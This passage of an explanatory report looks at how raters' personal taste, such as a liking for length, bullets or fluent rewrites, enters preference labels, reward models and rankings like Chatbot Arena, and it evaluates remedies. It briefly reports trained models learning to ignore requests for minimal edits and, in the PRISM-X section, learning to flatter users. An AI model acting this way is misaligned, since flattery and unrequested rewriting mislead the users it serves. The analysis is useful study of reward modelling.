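The paper describes its pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long texts account for part of the gap, since the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. Length may still have influenced the raters, and a model could have used it to predict which text they preferred.

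*Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors and fail to recognise subjective quality. They may instead have learned a taste that differs from that of the 11 trained raters. A reward model that favours tidy headings could easily prefer the formulaic story that the raters marked down. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a high score on general preference data is little evidence that a reward model can judge a story.

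### Labels for minimal edits

Taste can enter the labels for minimal edits when raters see neither the request nor the original text. Suppose a project collects pairs of edits for people who asked only to have their mistakes corrected. One edit in each pair fixes the mistakes, and the other also rewrites half the sentences. The form shows raters only the finished texts.

These raters can't tell which sentences were already acceptable, so they will probably choose the text that reads better. If they choose the rewrite 75% of the time, its reward will be higher by ln 3 (about 1.10). With a penalty of 0.2, this multiplies the odds of rewriting by 243. A model that rewrote too much in 20% of such requests would end up doing so in 98% of them.

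The reward model is normally given the request even if the raters didn't see it. It therefore learns that a rewrite is a good response to "correct only the mistakes", and the language model learns to ignore the word "only". Careful raters can't prevent this, because they may have answered the question on the form correctly.

Showing raters the original and the request would help only if the candidate edits differ in what the raters care about. Movva and colleagues call the differences between the responses in a dataset its "measurable preferences", because labels can record a preference only about something that varies. If both edits rewrite half of a letter, a rater who wants a lighter edit can't vote for one. The label will record which rewrite the rater preferred, and training will reward rewriting again.

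Earlier studies support parts of this argument. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that crowdworkers ranked fluent rewrites above minimal edits, although these raters compared versions of the same sentence. In Zhu and colleagues' work on code, a model rewarded only for passing tests kept making unneeded changes, but largely stopped when the reward penalised them. Neither study tested whether training on human preferences for finished prose produces a model that over-edits.

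To test this directly, researchers could have two groups of raters compare the same pairs of edits. One group would see only the finished texts, while the other would also see the original and the request. The researchers would then train a model on each group's labels and compare how many unneeded changes the two models made. If the argument is right, the model trained on the first group's labels should make more unneeded changes without correcting more errors.

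### When users share the taste

One defence of these labels is that many users like long, well-formatted answers, and a model should give users what they like. This argument is reasonable for Chatbot Arena, where the person voting also made the request, but weaker for labels from paid raters.

Even the near-universal use of bullets in the worked example is defensible. Suppose 70% of requesters prefer bullets and the model has no information about any individual's preference. If it used bullets at random in 70% of its answers, it would satisfy 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of requesters. Always using them would satisfy 70%, so exaggerating the majority's preference is the better policy in this case.

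Usually, however, the model has other evidence about which format to use. A requester may ask for a paragraph or write in a way that suggests they want one, or the text may have to persuade a reader who needs to follow an argument. A reward that adds the same amount for bullets in every case makes the model less responsive to this evidence. The 30% who prefer prose also get a format they like less each time, and a model could serve many of them better by paying attention to the request.

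The defence also depends on which users the developer means. Reddit users favour slang and PRISM's participants favour formality, so labels from one group are poor evidence about the other. Visitors who vote soon after reading may also favour an answer that looks helpful before they have tried to use it. Readers can rate two texts about equally but understand one better, as the trial of medical summaries showed.

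Someone who asks a model to correct only the mistakes has already stated a preference, so a broader rewrite is hard to defend on the grounds that many other people would have enjoyed it.

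## Correcting for taste in training and evaluation

Raters' personal taste, recorded in their labels, affects both the ranking of finished models and the training of new ones. Rankings are easier to correct because evaluators can adjust the votes they already have. Correcting training usually requires collecting new labels or using the old ones differently.

### Style control

Style control adds style features to the regression that turns votes into a ranking, so that developers can compare models as if their answers looked alike. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for Chatbot Arena. An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking gives each model a single strength, $\beta$. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers, $z$:

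$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma z$$

The weight $\gamma$ measures how much voters as a whole reward the feature. The regression estimates $\gamma$ together with the models' strengths $\beta$, and developers then rank the models by $\beta$ alone.

Suppose model L usually writes longer answers than model S, and people compare them 1,000 times.

| | Comparisons | L wins | L's share |
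|---|---|---|---|
| L's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| S's answer is longer | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

L wins more votes, so it ranks first. But S wins 70% of the time when it has the longer answer, and L wins only 60% when it does. If $z$ is 1 when L's answer is longer and −1 when S's is, the two rows give:

$$\beta_L - \beta_S + \gamma = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41, \qquad \beta_L - \beta_S - \gamma = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = -0.85$$

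So $\gamma$ is 0.63 and $\beta_L - \beta_S$ is −0.22. If the answers were of equal length, L would win about 45% of the time, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

LMSYS controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more when the other answer has 20 than when it has 500. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249 after rescaling, compared with 0.031 for lists. One extra unit of length would raise an even chance of winning to 56%, compared with 51% for one extra unit of lists. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

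The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably. This table shows four of the 20 models that LMSYS listed, and models can share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

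LMSYS cites an earlier use of this idea, length-controlled AlpacaEval, which adjusts an automatic evaluation for length. The method divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and passes the result through a function that levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one.

Chatbot Arena has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that it still uses style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the controlled features, which lowered the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

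A single style weight doesn't suit every task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that its search leaderboard returned to the standard Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. A weight estimated from all kinds of requests could also be wrong for cover letters.

### When better answers are longer

Style control can remove real quality along with taste. LMSYS itself acknowledges this, giving the example of a step-by-step answer, which may be both longer and more likely to be correct.

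Raters may vote for longer answers because they like length or because those answers are more useful, and votes alone can't distinguish the two reasons. Style control can separate them only because it gives each model a single strength for all its answers. It therefore assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, and it attributes any extra votes they win to style.

In the example, L has the longer answer in 80% of comparisons and the shorter one in 20%, so the average of $z$ is 0.6. If a share $u$ of the weight on length comes from extra content that people needed, L deserves an average credit of 0.6 × 0.63 × $u$, or 0.38$u$. When $u$ is more than about 0.59, this credit exceeds S's lead of 0.22 and L should keep first place. The table of votes isn't enough to determine $u$.

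The objection doesn't apply to loading time or an answer's position on the screen, since neither is a property of the text. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for a preference for the left-hand answer in one type of vote, and that correction doesn't harm readers. For length and formatting, it's safer to publish the rankings with and without the adjustment, and a model that leads both probably deserves its place.

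Using the same method in training is harder. A reward model takes the whole text as input, so it can learn to reward length even if the developer adds a separate term for length. The developer has to measure the taste another way, such as with the probe pairs described earlier. If bullets add 0.85 to the reward on pairs with the same content, the developer can subtract 0.85 from the reward of every bulleted answer. This works only if bullets add about the same amount for all requests, which the developer should check first.

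### Dropping disputed pairs or calling them ties

When raters disagree about a pair, a project can keep every vote, take the majority, drop the pair or record a tie. Suppose three raters judge each pair. In some pairs, the content is identical and 70% of raters prefer the bulleted version. In others, one text has a real fault and 90% of raters choose the text without it. The table gives the reward gap that best fits each set of labels.

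| Policy | Gap for bullets | Gap for the fault | Bullets relative to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | 0.85 | 2.20 | 39% |
| Take the majority | 1.29 | 3.55 | 36% |
| Drop disputed pairs | 2.54 | 6.59 | 39% |
| Record disputed pairs as ties | 0.65 | 1.85 | 35% |

Dropping disputed pairs removes 63% of the pairs that differ only in bullets, but the bulleted version wins 93% of those that remain. The reward gaps for bullets and for the fault both triple, so their ratio stays the same. The larger rewards also weaken the effect of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Recording ties does slightly better, but none of the four policies removes a taste that most raters share.

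Recording split votes as ties matters more when tastes are evenly divided. A two-to-one vote is then mostly luck, and a tie stops the reward model from learning a preference from it. This loses some real information, since a single careless rater can turn a sound judgement into a tie.

### Predicting disagreement

Few projects can afford several raters for every pair, so Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict how far raters would disagree. Their main version gives each response an average reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which represents the spread of opinion about it. The model uses these to calculate how likely each verdict is. A difference in reward of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

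Take two pairs in which response A has an average reward 0.5 higher than response B. In one pair opinions of each response hardly vary, and in the other they vary a lot. If the two rewards vary independently, the predictions are:

| Verdict | $\sigma$ = 0.3 for each response | $\sigma$ = 1.5 for each response |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 32% |
| A slightly better | 49% | 18% |
| Tie | 49% | 18% |
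| B slightly better | 1% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 17% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs the same score gap. A developer who also has the spread can see that the second pair is likely to divide people, and can leave it out of training or handle it separately.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a model that predicts how likely a response is to receive each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. The table shows how often each model picked the response that raters preferred, and its AUROC for distinguishing pairs that raters strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

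| Reward model | MultiPref: correct | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: correct | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues correctly describe this as an improvement of 0.16 in AUROC, but that figure makes the new models look better than they are. The standard models started below 0.5, the value for random guessing, so the new ones are only 0.08 to 0.15 better than chance. A developer who used them to discard disputed pairs would also discard many good ones. The main version did predict spread while remaining as accurate as the standard models. Zhang and colleagues leave training a language model on these rewards to future work.

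The best-demonstrated use so far is cleaning up evaluations. Zhang and colleagues ranked the requests in WildBench, a test judged by a language model, by how divisive the answers were likely to be, and read the top 50. In 21 of them the dispute was about whether to refuse, and in eight the request was unclear. In six of those eight, one model asked for clarification, and the judge marked it as the loser five times. The method found real problems, but most had little to do with taste in prose.

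Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed a cheaper way to allow for disagreement. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin, $m$. If $k$ of the ten votes go to one response:

$$m = \frac{|k - 5|}{5}$$

The margin is 1 when all ten votes agree, 0.4 when they split seven to three, and 0 when they split evenly. Training adds this margin to the usual gap required between the preferred response's reward and the other's, so the rewards move further apart when voters agree more.

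To test this, three people estimated, for each of 150 pairs, how many people in ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs where the request had several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On pairs where the request had one right answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement occurred where it was expected, but it is small. With 106 pairs, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.69, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests because both models were tested on the same pairs.

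A bigger worry is that the ten votes come from one language model with some randomness in its output, which isn't much like asking ten people. If the model has a taste for long answers, all ten votes may go to the longer one, and the margin will be the same as if ten people had agreed.

### Training on checklists

A project can avoid overall preferences by rewarding outputs for meeting specific requirements. Someone turns each task brief into a list of yes-or-no questions, a person or a model answers them for each output, and the share of yes answers becomes the reward.

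The checklist below for "tidy up the English" shows what this changes when applied to the fluent and faithful edits of the volunteer's note about the park bins.

| Question | Fluent edit | Faithful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it say the trial lasted six weeks? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it say "about" a fifth? | No | Yes |
| Does it say that rain may explain part of the difference? | No | Yes |
| Does it attribute the complaint to two wardens? | No | Yes |
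| Does it say the trial is worth repeating in summer? | No | Yes |
| Does it put the repeat before any purchase? | No | Yes |
| Is the English correct? | Yes | Yes |

The fluent edit scores 2 out of 7, regardless of how many raters would have enjoyed it. But the share of questions passed doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. An edit that got everything right except the order of trial and purchase would score 6 out of 7, even though its advice would waste the council's money. The checklist should therefore mark the questions from the "failure" entry of the brief, and an output that fails any of them should get no reward.

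Narrow questions leave less room for taste but don't exclude it. "Is it engaging?" would still leave full room for taste, and "Is it well organised?" might too if the person answering likes headings. A checklist, like any written instructions, can also reflect its author's taste. Some projects, such as the one in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, learn their checklists from human preferences, so a question such as "Does it use headings?" can get onto the list simply because raters like headings. Someone should delete that question unless the request gives a reason to use headings.

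Checklists also don't measure qualities that nobody put on them. Two edits that both score 7 out of 7 earn the same reward, even if one is wooden. A developer can use overall preferences to choose between outputs that pass. This brings back some taste, but taste can no longer outweigh a missing fact. Writing the lists is expensive. If a language model drafts them, someone should compare a sample with lists that people wrote from the same briefs.

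### Training on edits

For minimal edits, the reward can count the changes directly. The simplest version adds a point for each error fixed and subtracts $\lambda$ for each unneeded change:

$$r = \text{errors fixed} - \lambda \times \text{unneeded changes}$$

In the example from the discussion of minimal edits, editor A fixed seven errors and made one unneeded change, while editor B fixed nine and made 16. A scores $7 - \lambda$ and B scores $9 - 16\lambda$, so A scores higher when $\lambda$ is more than 2/15, or about 0.13. B scores higher only if the requester would be willing to check 15 more unneeded changes to have two more errors fixed.

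The choice of $\lambda$ also determines how likely a change must be to fix an error before a model should make it. The probability must be greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 12% when $\lambda$ is 0.13, 50% when it is 1, and 67% when it is 2. The 67% threshold is the one F0.5 set for editor A. If a developer sets $\lambda$ very high, the model will leave mistakes in the text.

The best evidence for penalising unneeded changes is still Zhu and colleagues' work on code, where they knew the smallest repair. In prose, someone has to decide which changes were unneeded. A program that only counts differences from the original would penalise a necessary correction as much as a change made for taste, so the points for fixing an error have to exceed the penalty for making the change.

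A developer can also train a model to imitate professional editors, but the model will also learn any preferential changes the editors made out of habit. Before training, the developer can sort a sample of the changes into the four kinds used for rating and undo the preferential ones. The developer should also include plenty of sentences that need no correction in the training data, as Staruch and colleagues did.

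Edits by the requester are different because the requester's taste counts. Someone who deletes every exclamation mark from a draft shows quite precisely what they dislike. But people tend to accept much of a draft as it is, as participants did in Baumler and colleagues' study, so their edits understate how different the text would be if they had written it themselves.

### Taste as the user's setting

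If people want different things and the task doesn't settle which is better, a model could learn what each user likes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting back people who had given their preferences for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Of those invited, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A pooled model had extra training on everyone's PRISM ratings. A personalised model had the same kind of training plus a small set of learned numbers for each participant, which it used as a prefix to every request. A fourth model had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its prompt.

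| Model | Chosen after one answer | Rating out of 100, against generic | Weekly price people would pay, against generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled training. Personal data added about 1.5 points out of 100. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between personalised and pooled training wasn't significant. Similarly, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that personal information hardly improved predictions on the original PRISM data.

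Even the improvement from pooled training is partly due to length. First answers averaged 306 characters from the generic model, 355 from the two trained models and 262 from the model with a description in its prompt. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by 1.25, while the measured advantages over the generic model were 1.31 for pooled training and 1.46 for personalised training. For the prompted model, being 44 characters shorter would lower the odds to 0.82 times the generic model's, and the measured figure was 0.80. Length could therefore account for nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage and most of the pooled model's advantage. Kirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a regression, in which only the personalised model kept a clear advantage on every measure. However,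 longer answers may also have been more useful, so raters may not have been responding to length alone.

Training also made the models more specific, which participants rewarded most. But it also made them flatter users more and talk more like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings for both. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. Flattery is also a problem for a user who asks for comments on a draft, because a model that has learned that this user likes praise will be less useful for criticism.

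These results leave open whether letting users choose would help. The descriptions in the prompt contained demographic details, or a summary that GPT-4o wrote from each participant's history. Nobody tested a plain setting such as "short answers, no bullets", and a larger gain seems possible when preferences don't have to be inferred. Participants rated being asked for their preferences at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and having them inferred at 53. Their preferences also seemed stable, because 92% agreed that what they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted, though it's easy to agree with one's own words.

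A user's setting should apply only where the task brief leaves a choice open. Someone who likes chatty answers may still need a formal letter to a court, because a judge will read it.

Checking personalisation requires real users. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models well. But it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance, even when given that person's own conversations. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

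The same training method might also help remove taste. A project could use it to train a personal prefix for each paid rater alongside a generic one, then release the model with only the generic prefix. Each rater's peculiarities would stay in their personal prefix, but anything the raters had in common would still end up in the generic one. *PRISM-X* didn't test this use, which would need far more judgements per person than most of its participants gave.

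### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy suits a particular symptom, and the check should use texts and people that played no part in the correction.

| Symptom | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Models with long or heavily formatted answers lead the ranking | Style control | Count the facts each brief requires; models that rise shouldn't be leaving more of them out |
| The reward model prefers bullets when the content is the same | Subtract the preference measured on probe pairs | New probe pairs score about equally, and bullets still win when the request calls for them |
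| The reward model is confident about pairs that divide raters | Record ties, or predict the spread of opinion | Collect several new votes per pair and compare the split with the prediction |
| Well-written answers win despite missing or false claims | Checklists written from the brief | New raters with the source find fewer such faults in the trained model's answers |
| The model rewrites text when asked only to correct it | Penalise unneeded changes, or train on sorted professional edits | Count unneeded changes and missed errors in new texts, including some with no errors |
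| Users want different styles and the task allows all of them | A setting that the user controls | The same users compare answers with the setting on and off, without knowing which is which |
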